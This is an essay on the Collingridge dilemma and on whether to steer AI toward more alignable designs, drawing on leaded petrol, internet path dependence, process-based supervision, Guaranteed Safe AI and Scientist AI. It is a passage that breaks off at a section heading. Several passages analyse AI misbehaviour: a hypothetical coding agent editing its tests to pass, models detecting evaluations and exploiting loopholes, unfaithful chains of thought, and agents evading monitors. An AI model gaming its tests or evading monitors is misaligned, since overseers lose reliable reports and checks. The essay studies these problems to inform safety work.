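# The Collingridge dilemma and the steering of AI design choices

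## The dilemma and the AI choices it bears on

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. Early on, people can change a technology cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to say what to change. Later the effects are clear, but by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers on the governance of new technologies have discussed it ever since.

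One AI choice the dilemma bears on is which design to build. Developers could build advanced AI in several ways, and some may be more *alignable*, meaning that it is more feasible to make the resulting systems do what their developers intend and to check that they do. People concerned with safety could push the field toward the designs that look more alignable, or they could let designs compete and work on making the winner safe. Pushing takes the least effort early, when the case for any particular design is weakest.

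### The information problem and the power problem

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge's original statement of the dilemma, which ends "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." In the first half of the sentence, Collingridge claims that people cannot know enough about a young technology's harms to *warrant* controlling it, not that they know nothing about the technology. How serious this *information problem* is therefore depends partly on how much evidence people demand before they act.

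The *power problem* is that by the time the need for change is clear, investments, habits and other technologies have grown up around the original choice, and the people who want to change it may lack the means. Research eases the information problem but does not directly ease the power problem, which gets worse if everyone waits for the research to finish. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to undo.

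### Leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", the premature ignition of fuel. Petrol containing it went on sale early in 1923 (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's history for the European Environment Agency, describes a chemistry professor's warning to the US Public Health Service the year before that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had no experimental data but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead.

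In autumn 1924 five workers died within days at one New Jersey plant that made the additive, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Large doses were clearly dangerous, but nobody had good evidence on how small doses would affect the public over many years. A conference that the Surgeon General called in May 1925 centred on this lack of evidence. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the harm would build so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public or the government noticed. He was describing the power problem 55 years before Collingridge did. On the other side, Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised that the company would withdraw the additive if anyone showed an actual hazard, and argued that nobody should discard something so useful on the basis of opinion.

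A committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, warned that longer exposure might show otherwise, and asked for the research to continue. As Nriagu recounts, the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies, and the industry paid for all of them for the next forty years.

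Kehoe ran the laboratory that did much of this work. He compared men who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. When he accepted that the second group had also been breathing lead, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and drew the same conclusion. His findings came to determine the accepted threshold for safe exposure, which was wrong. Genus and Stirling trace the term "Kehoe problem", which describes a field where a few experts dominate the research, to this episode. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe had never had an unexposed comparison group. US health officials lowered the level they defined as elevated in a child's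 blood from 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s to 10 by the early 1990s.

By the late 1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules to phase it down in 1973, and manufacturers fought the rules up to the Supreme Court. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995, seventy years after the conference.

The case is not a pure instance of either problem. Several experts named the right hazard at the start, and the ignorance lasted as long as it did partly because the people funding the research had little reason to end it. Nor was the cost of change as high as its opponents claimed. In 1973 industry advertisements put the loss from removing lead at a million barrels of oil a day, where the EPA's estimate was 30,000. It also helped that lead ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors decided in 1970 to install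 in order to meet clean-air law. (Needleman did some of the key research on lead and children's intelligence and the industry attacked him for it, so his account of the companies' motives calls for a little caution. The dates and the blood measurements stand without it.)

Alcohol blends were an available alternative that also prevented knock. In October 1921, Midgley drove a car on a 30% blend to an engineers' meeting to promote them, though he conceded that alcohol was expensive. By April 1925, after money had been invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. The Surgeon General had meant to spend two or three days of the conference on alternatives, but the conference ended in under seven hours with no discussion of them. When Thomas Reed of MIT began to investigate alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had already done so.

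### Uses, pace and design

The 1925 conference considered whether to permit a product and barely discussed which product to make. Those are separate decisions, and AI involves at least three that people often treat as one.

Regulating the *uses* of AI means deciding what people may do with it and under what duties. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates uses, sorting systems into risk classes and attaching obligations to each. Writers who apply the Collingridge dilemma to AI often have law in mind. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, use the dilemma to explain why legislators find AI bills so hard to assess. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that governments make the dilemma worse when they write AI laws to gain an edge over other states. Setting the *pace* means slowing, pausing or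 speeding up development. Choosing among *designs* means influencing what kind of system developers build.

Three kinds of decision could affect an AI system that helps a hospital choose which patients to treat first. A regulator could require a doctor's signature on every decision the system informs. A government could delay the training of more powerful models for a year. Developers and their funders could favour a model whose reasoning a doctor can read over one whose reasoning nobody can. These decisions affect each other, since a slower pace leaves more time to find out which designs can be aligned, and a signature rule makes readable reasoning more valuable. But one can become hard to reverse while the others remain open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Very little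 of their dependence on AI is tied to a particular design, because most of them would not notice if the underlying design changed. *Paradigm steering*, the deliberate effort to make one way of building AI prevail over another because it looks easier to align, concerns only the third decision, the choice of design.

### What an AI paradigm consists of

An *AI paradigm* is a broad way of building AI that most leading developers share. It has several layers, and developers can change one without changing all the others.

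| Layer | What it settles | Usual choice | A rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Which calculations are fast and cheap | Graphics processors and similar chips, which multiply large grids of numbers | Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the firing of nerve cells |
| Architecture | How information moves through the model | The transformer | Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward |
| Training method | What behaviour the model acquires | Text prediction, then reinforcement learning on results | Rewards for individual steps that a reviewer approves |
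| Form of reasoning | Where the intermediate work happens | Written chain of thought | Latent reasoning |
| Tools and permissions | What the system can do in the world | Agents that run code and browse the web | Systems that only answer questions, or ask before they act |

The *transformer*, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values, called weights, that are set by training. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of processing blocks. In each block, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. Earlier tokens that match the current one better contribute more. Each one's share is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *q* is the current token's query vector, *k* is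 the earlier token's key vector, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the number of blocks is fixed, a standard transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, so a longer chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text it generates.

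Developers first train such a model to predict enormous amounts of text. Then they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward might come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, which may not be the behavior the developer wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates their intent.

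*Chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers or acts. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computing power on such steps has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. In *latent reasoning*, the model does not write these steps out. In one version, it takes its own internal list of numbers as its next input, without producing a token in between. A list of several thousand numbers can carry far more information than a token, which carries at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). But a person cannot read the list without separate tools for decoding the model's internal states.

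The outermost layer is ordinary software that determines whether the model can send email, spend money or change files, which actions need permission, and what gets logged.

### Why one design might be more alignable than another

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the easiest way to do that is to edit the tests.

If the agent reasons in a written chain of thought, the plan to edit the tests may appear in the text, where a person or a second model can catch it before the agent acts. With latent reasoning, the same plan exists only as numbers. Written reasoning therefore makes a system easier for developers to check, but only to the extent that the text reflects what actually led to the action. A chain of thought can leave out or misstate those causes.

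The training method affects what the agent tends to do in the first place. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, an agent that edits the tests gets full reward, and training makes it more likely to do so again. If a reviewer instead scores each step and recognises the edit as cheating, training makes it less likely. But reviewing steps takes time, and the agent gets no reward for a good method that reviewers don't understand, so it may end up less capable than a rival trained with a cruder reward. It may also learn to produce steps that only look sound.

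Both contrasts are based on how the designs work, so they can be argued early. Neither establishes how large the advantage would be in a much more capable system. A design can also do well on one count and badly on the other, such as a model whose reasoning is readable but whose training rewards only results.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that is the closest present-day counterpart for AI to Collingridge's statement. Their report had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench interventions that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

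Collingridge worried that the technology would become too hard to change, whereas in the evidence dilemma the danger of acting early is that a bad policy will be hard to undo. The evidence dilemma also concerns policy in general, applying equally to reporting duties, safety tests or limits on use, and it offers little guidance on whether developers should prefer one design to another.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Unlike lead in a Greenland ice core, a model can change its behaviour when it is measured, so the information problem may not ease simply because time passes and independent people start looking. How fast it eases may depend on the design they are studying, which is a reason to care about design early. But if an intervention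 pushes toward one design and succeeds, money and habits gather around that design, and any early mistake about how well it can be aligned gets built into the technology.

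## The case for steering early

People who want to steer AI design early accept that nobody can predict a design's effects in detail. They think it is possible to know enough to choose between designs anyway, and that the chance to choose will not last. Their argument has four premises:

- Some designs are more alignable than others, by enough to matter.
- The first design to succeed draws most of the later investment, and its rivals fall behind whether or not they were better.
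- Some errors are permanent. If developers lose control of a very capable system, they may get no second attempt with a better design.
- People can judge general properties of a design, such as whether anyone can read its reasoning, before they know its effects in detail.

If all of this is true, developers and their funders should push the field toward the more alignable design while its direction is still easy to change.

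The argument depends most on the claim that people can judge general properties early, because it is the only premise that addresses the information problem. A funder who accepted only the other premises would know that the field was about to make an important and lasting choice of design, but not which design to support.

The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that the people who want to steer have enough money, authority or influence to change the field's direction.

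### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The broadest version of the argument applies to technology in general. *Differential technology development* means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protections come before the dangers they protect against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea under a nearly identical name in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes his definition: "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

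Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would prevent every violation and with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. He thought people could still change how fast technologies were developed and in what order, for example by developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons. Nielsen thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. Locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar, and opposition to nuclear power plausibly made some nuclear technologies too expensive for anyone to develop. If that is right, people can change a technology's commercial potential as well as its timing, and steering is more feasible than Bostrom's argument implies.

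*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the academic literature on innovation policy. Its model case is climate change, where governments reduced the risk from one set of technologies by advancing low-emission energy. The paper proposes delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. Paradigm steering is mostly a case of substitution, since its supporters want a different design to do the same job. According to the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the approach is useful only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and can change the relative timing of advances. These correspond to the information problem and the power problem, and the paper concludes only that both requirements are "sometimes viable".

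Nielsen doubts that people can meet the first condition often enough. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought that President Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more likely. Some people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others say they are obviously dangerous, because companies or governments could use them to dominate individuals. In 2002, Bostrom's own list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, partly because it would help with defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. He also considers dealing with problems just in time, when they are imminent or well understood, but doesn't settle the matter. He advises having independent people re-evaluate such judgements regularly.

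The mathematician John von Neumann raised a related objection in 1955, which Nielsen quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He thought any search for "automatically safe channels" of progress would end in frustration, and that the only safeguard was a long series of small, correct decisions.

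These objections are weaker against paradigm steering than against the general idea. Whether a missile shield makes the world safer depends on who owns it and how their rivals respond. Researchers can answer a narrower question, such as whether a person can follow a model's reasoning, by testing a system that exists. But if the safer design succeeds, its effect on overall safety is still uncertain. People might trust it enough to put it in charge of things they would never have handed to a less readable system, and the total risk might not fall by much.

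### The internet's early design

The premise that the first successful design keeps its lead needs historical evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024, includes a recent attempt to provide some. One of its main principles is that early design choices, both technical and political, create *path dependence*, meaning they keep limiting the available options long after the original reasons for those choices have gone.

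Their example is the internet. Its first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, and security was not a priority. Researchers warned about this early. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and argued that the disorder of most operating systems made security very hard to achieve. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 commercial service providers, governments, rights holders and ordinary users all had a stake in the network as it was. Bommasani and colleagues write that the flaws "had effectively become locked in".

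This is reasonable evidence that an early choice can last for decades after people know what is wrong with it. It is weaker evidence that early choices usually do, because the example comes from a problem that everyone knows persisted, and Bommasani and colleagues don't set it against early choices that engineers later reversed without much trouble. Nor do they show that a more secure internet would have spread. They credit the early design with the benefits of a global, open network, and a stricter one might have lost to a competitor that was easier to join. (Their figures for the cost of the mistake are not much help either. They put the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars annually" and consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.)

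Bommasani and colleagues also concede that AI differs significantly from the internet. For example, developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its deployment. They recommend risk assessment, transparency and oversight early on, but take no position on which kind of AI to build. Their argument therefore supports the premise about persistence, but a supporter of steering still has to show that one design is better.

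### Supervising the process or the outcome

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun tried to show this for training methods in a post for the research organisation Ought (2022). They place AI systems on a spectrum from *outcome-based* to *process-based*. Developers train an outcome-based system all at once to get good final results. For a process-based system, they divide the task into steps that a person can understand and supervise each step directly.

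Suppose the task is to answer questions using the web. In the outcome-based version, a developer trains one neural network to turn questions into answers that score well. In the process-based version, the developer trains separate networks to write search queries, pick out the relevant passages and summarise them, each from human examples or feedback on that step. Ought favours systems in which each part has a role that makes sense on its own. People can then trust a result because they understand the parts and how they work together. Before the James Webb Space Telescope launched, it had no record of success, but engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

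Ought gives two reasons to prefer this. The first is that some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over thirty years, produce outcomes too late to be useful for training. The second is that a supervisor who judges the steps depends less on a final score that the system could game, as the coding agent could by editing its tests.

The case for acting early also rests on the claim that both approaches are "attractors", meaning that a field or system that adopts one tends to keep it. For outcomes, this can happen when a team with the three-part system above tracks how users rate the answers and finds that it can raise the ratings by training all three parts together. The query-writer may then start to produce text that helps the summariser but is no longer a sensible query. Nobody can check or replace one part separately any more, so going back means rebuilding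 the system.

Ought imagines a process-based system that reviews proposed changes to itself. One component suggests adjusting some weights because this improves the overall score. Another rejects the suggestion because the change would blur the components' separate roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is a narrower attractor. It applies only to individual systems, and it assumes a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and components that don't.

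A bigger difficulty is that the mechanism explains how a system could remain process-based, but not why its owner would keep the reviewing component. An owner who removes it gets a better score, and so does any competitor who never had it. Early steering is attractive partly because a small push is supposed to be enough, after which investment and habit keep the field on course. If the field drifts toward outcome-based systems whenever the pressure stops, supporters of process-based systems have to keep pushing indefinitely.

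In 2022 Ought considered the contest between step-by-step supervision and training on results still open. Most software was still built from separate, understandable parts, but image recognition and language processing had both moved from structured systems to systems trained as a whole. Since then the leading developers have made reinforcement learning on results a standard stage of training, which is roughly what one would have expected from that history. Their models do write out chains of thought that people can read, even though step-by-step supervision did not become the usual way to train them.

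### Guaranteed Safe AI

Another way to get a more alignable system is to leave the AI model alone and change what surrounds it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name *Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of approaches that aim at a quantitative guarantee about what a system will do, which outsiders can check. Such a system needs three things besides the AI:

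- A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *verifier* checks the AI or its output against the specification, given the world model. It produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation.

One of their examples is translating software from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier looks for a proof that the translation meets the specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore rely on the result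 without understanding the language model or even the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give this kind of confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each one, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Engineers can write an accurate model by hand for an aircraft controller, but this is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice, and "harm" has no agreed formal definition.

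Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can endanger humanity by reliably carrying out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI needs a model good enough for one plan to work, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every effect relevant to safety.

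They give two reasons to do this work early. First, nobody knows when AI will reach particular levels of danger, so they want an "anytime" portfolio of research, with the best available protection ready whenever it is needed. The portfolio includes cheap methods such as testing as well as the ambitious ones. Second, developers have to pay for thorough testing again with each new model, but once people have written good specifications and built verifiers that work at scale, checking the next model should be much cheaper. Investing earlier lets more models benefit.

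Guaranteed Safe AI also has a practical advantage over most forms of steering. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers build the AI, so supporters don't have to persuade the industry to give up the transformer, only to put a verifier between the model and the world. That is still a large request.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent public money on this approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme due to end in 2027. David Dalrymple directed the programme. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and then use that success to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

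In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded him as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from training AI models to building verification tools. She also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the pace of progress has falsified one hypothesis behind the original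 plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

By late 2026 the programme was still funding new projects and was building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

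The specialised AI became unnecessary because the dominant design improved faster than expected, but the work on verification tools was still useful. This supports investing early in things that don't depend on which design wins. The gatekeeper, however, was the part meant to change how the whole industry deploys AI. Starting early did not give ARIA the power to carry that through, and the programme gave up its original goal in about two years.

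The toolkit's effects are also ambiguous in the way that worried Nielsen. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier companies could use it to train their next models in formal reasoning, and that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof must cover every case. Better formal reasoning would help people verify AI-written software, but it would also make the dominant models more capable.

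### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who is a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has developed one strand of it into a design of its own. Machine-learning systems are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues attribute to him, a neural network learns to estimate how probable each of many theories is, given the data, instead of settling on a single theory. By Bayes' rule,

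P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) · P(*T*),

so a theory *T* gets more weight if it was plausible to begin with and if it predicted the data *D* well. Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a new compound equally well and were equally plausible beforehand, and only one of them implies that the compound is toxic. A system that picks one theory may report that the compound is safe. A system that keeps both reports a 50% chance that it is toxic. Exact calculation over all possible theories is infeasible, but the approximation should improve with more computing power. Developers can also favour theories that translate into ordinary language, so that people can inspect them.

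In 2025 Bengio proposed building AI along these lines, called it *Scientist AI*, and founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. He wants a Scientist AI to have no goals. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it would not act to bring anything about. He considers this urgent because companies are putting their effort into agents, which pursue goals.

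People want agents because agents get things done, so a system that only answers questions may lose to them commercially even if it is safer. Bengio's proposal partly addresses this problem by using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. In that role it doesn't need to compete with agents, but the agents that the design was supposed to make unnecessary would still exist.

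### Acting now or before a deadline

These arguments all show that steering has to happen before some point, but most don't show that it should happen now. In differential technology development, the protection has to arrive before the danger, but not by any particular date. The Morris worm came twelve years after the 1976 article, and the internet became a mass commercial technology only after that. Bommasani and colleagues say that the opportunity to govern AI well "may not remain open indefinitely", which is true whether that opportunity ends next year or in 2040. If it lasts several more years, waiting would give people better evidence about which design to favour.

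Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, argue that it is "crucial to push toward process-based training now", but they end by predicting that trouble with early advanced systems would probably make the advantage of process-based systems clear. They expect that people would then switch for the most important uses, provided that somebody had already worked out how to build such systems well. This prediction supports developing the know-how now and switching later. It is also in tension with their claim that outcome-based systems are hard to leave once they are established.

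One reason to start that kind of preparation long before any deadline is that verifiers and specifications take years to build, and nobody knows how many years are left. Another is that waiting won't by itself produce much of the evidence about a rival design, because someone has to build the design first. Researchers can study the dominant design at length because companies spend billions on it. If nobody funds the alternatives, researchers will know no more in five years than they do today about how alignable those designs are, even though some of them might have been better.

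These reasons justify paying to build and test alternatives, but not pressing the whole field to commit to one of them. That would also require good evidence that the design is easier to align and that the chance to adopt it is about to disappear. A failed research programme wastes its budget, but a mistaken commitment could leave the industry with a worse design that is expensive to replace.

The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, though. An alternative that exists only in research papers falls further behind each year as engineers, chips and software accumulate around the dominant design. Companies can realistically switch to it only if it has its own users and regular investment, and providing those is already a mild form of steering. This is less of a problem for verification tools, because they can work with whichever model is ahead. The problem is much greater for process-based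 training and Scientist AI, since both require developers to build the AI itself differently.

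## The case for waiting and adapting to the design that wins

Some people concerned with safety think the field shouldn't try to pick a design at all. They would let developers settle on one for their own reasons, mostly cost and performance, and then work on making that design safe. Most of them want to put off betting on a design, but not safety work itself.

Alignment researchers and technology policy writers both defend this view, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. The researchers think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want to put scarce effort where it is most likely to matter. The policy writers mostly expect society to cope with AI as it has with other powerful technologies, and worry more about heavy-handed early control.

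### Working on the likeliest design

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that alignment research should concentrate on what he called *prosaic* AI. He meant AI that matches human abilities because developers have applied far more computing power to known learning methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at only "more than 10%", but researchers could already study the known methods, and nobody could say what a fundamentally new idea would look like.

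He also argued that waiting to learn the details would gain little. Suppose several designs might win, and work on aligning one is useless for the others. If the most likely design has probability *p* of winning, an hour spent on it today has probability *p* of being useful. An hour spent after the winner is known will go to the right design. Knowing the winner therefore makes the hour at most 1/*p* times as valuable, or 2.5 times if *p* is 40%. Real designs have a lot in common, so the true gain should be smaller.

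This is an average, though, and in the example there is still a 60% chance that the work will be useless. Christiano agreed in the comments on his post that an unlucky researcher might have radically less impact than one who had known what to work on. The calculation also covers only designs somebody has thought of. For designs nobody has thought of yet, he relied on the likelihood that they would reuse many existing techniques.

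Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that the field first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. If they were right, that would be a strong reason to steer AI toward a different design. Christiano replied that nobody had good evidence that the problem was infeasible, and that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He thought such evidence would be extremely valuable, because AI researchers would probably need it before they seriously considered another approach. Research on the most likely design could therefore produce the evidence needed to steer researchers away from it.

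Christiano was also fairly optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did, and thought there were several "saving throws", ways things could still turn out well after something went wrong.

His bet on known methods has held up well. He was less accurate about the training method, because he expected most of the ability to come from reinforcement learning, whereas language models get much of theirs from predicting text. He adapted, and by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

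Christiano's approach deals well with the information problem, but it may leave people facing the power problem with no alternative design. Researchers may be able to show that a design can't be aligned only after they have studied powerful versions of it, and by then companies will have invested heavily in it.

### Which safety work carries over between designs

Adapting is cheaper if safety work survives a change of design. So far, some of it has and some hasn't.

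Descriptions of problems have stayed relevant as designs changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems the year before the transformer appeared. One was reward hacking, which the coding agent does when it edits its own tests, though it runs on a kind of model that didn't exist in 2016.

Some methods have also carried over from one design to another. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict people's choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. Developers later used much the same procedure, with pairs of written answers instead of clips, to turn text predictors into chat assistants.

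Other methods haven't carried over to newer designs. *Concrete Problems* also discussed harmful side effects, and one proposed remedy was to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. Researchers developed such penalties mostly in small grid worlds, where a program can list every possible state and measure how far the agent has moved things from their original positions. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that browses the web and edits files. Much early writing on alignment also dealt with symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules and goals themselves. Advice on how to write a safe goal is of limited use when a system's goals come from training. Monitoring a model's chain of thought could also become less useful if developers switch to latent reasoning.

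Safety methods also have to keep working as systems become more capable. Taylor et al. (2016) wrote that solutions must work on machine-learning systems much more capable than existing ones, and that relying on a system not to discover some fact or think of some strategy is unsatisfactory. A monitor that catches an agent only because the agent doesn't know about the monitor would fail this test even if the design never changed.

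In these cases, the work that transferred didn't depend on how a particular system represented its goals or its reasoning. People who plan to adapt will have to redo the rest, so they need enough time after they learn which design has won and before that design becomes dangerous.

Adapting to a design also helps it win. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that alignment methods were instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models. Researchers who make the leading design more reliable make it easier to sell, which widens its lead over designs that might have been safer to begin with.

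### Muddling through and resilience

Discussions of technology policy usually start with the *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws that govern it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, described it in an essay for The Bridge (2018). In a follow-up for the blog Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he calls the Collingridge dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" that puts more stress on social causes and implies a solution. That solution is to control technologies early. He thinks this amounts to the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove a technology harmless before they may use it, and complains that its supporters rarely say in detail what they would do. He expects society to adapt and "muddle through", as it has before.

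Thierer is wrong to treat the pacing problem and the power problem as the same. The pacing problem exists because lawmakers are slow, but the power problem would exist even if they could act overnight. Lawmakers could have signed a ban on leaded petrol in a day in 1973, but carrying it out would have taken years because refineries and engines had been built around the additive. Collingridge also recommended decisions that are easy to undo, not early control as a general rule. Thierer's complaint about missing detail is a better one, and it applies to paradigm steering. Anyone who wants to steer has to name a design and explain who will make the industry adopt it.

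Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and think its largest effects will take decades. Researchers first have to improve AI methods, then companies have to build products with them, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they had to change their layouts to benefit. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to see what goes wrong and many places to intervene.

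Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs to be better able to limit it. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse won't reliably stop fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. In their view, the main defences against misaligned AI are also outside the model. For example, an agent can be limited to the files it needs, and an automatic cut-off can stop it when it exceeds a limit. These defences don't depend on predicting which design will win.

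Narayanan and Kapoor judge policies by whether they would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be false. Research funding, incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers pass this test. They also cautiously recommend encouraging competition through openly released models, but admit that this policy fails the test. It would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

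They are confident that control is manageable because they believe AI won't become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. If that is false, a system might get past all the filters, permissions and cut-offs, and resilience would depend on whether the winning design is aligned after all.

Narayanan and Kapoor support some research on alternative designs. They write that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misaligned behaviour, and they call research on designs less prone to specification gaming important. They also doubt how well competition between designs works. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer has stayed dominant despite well-known limitations. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in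 fields that publish more papers. If that describes AI, the winning design may owe its position partly to early popularity, and competition won't reliably select the best one.

### Correcting harms as they appear

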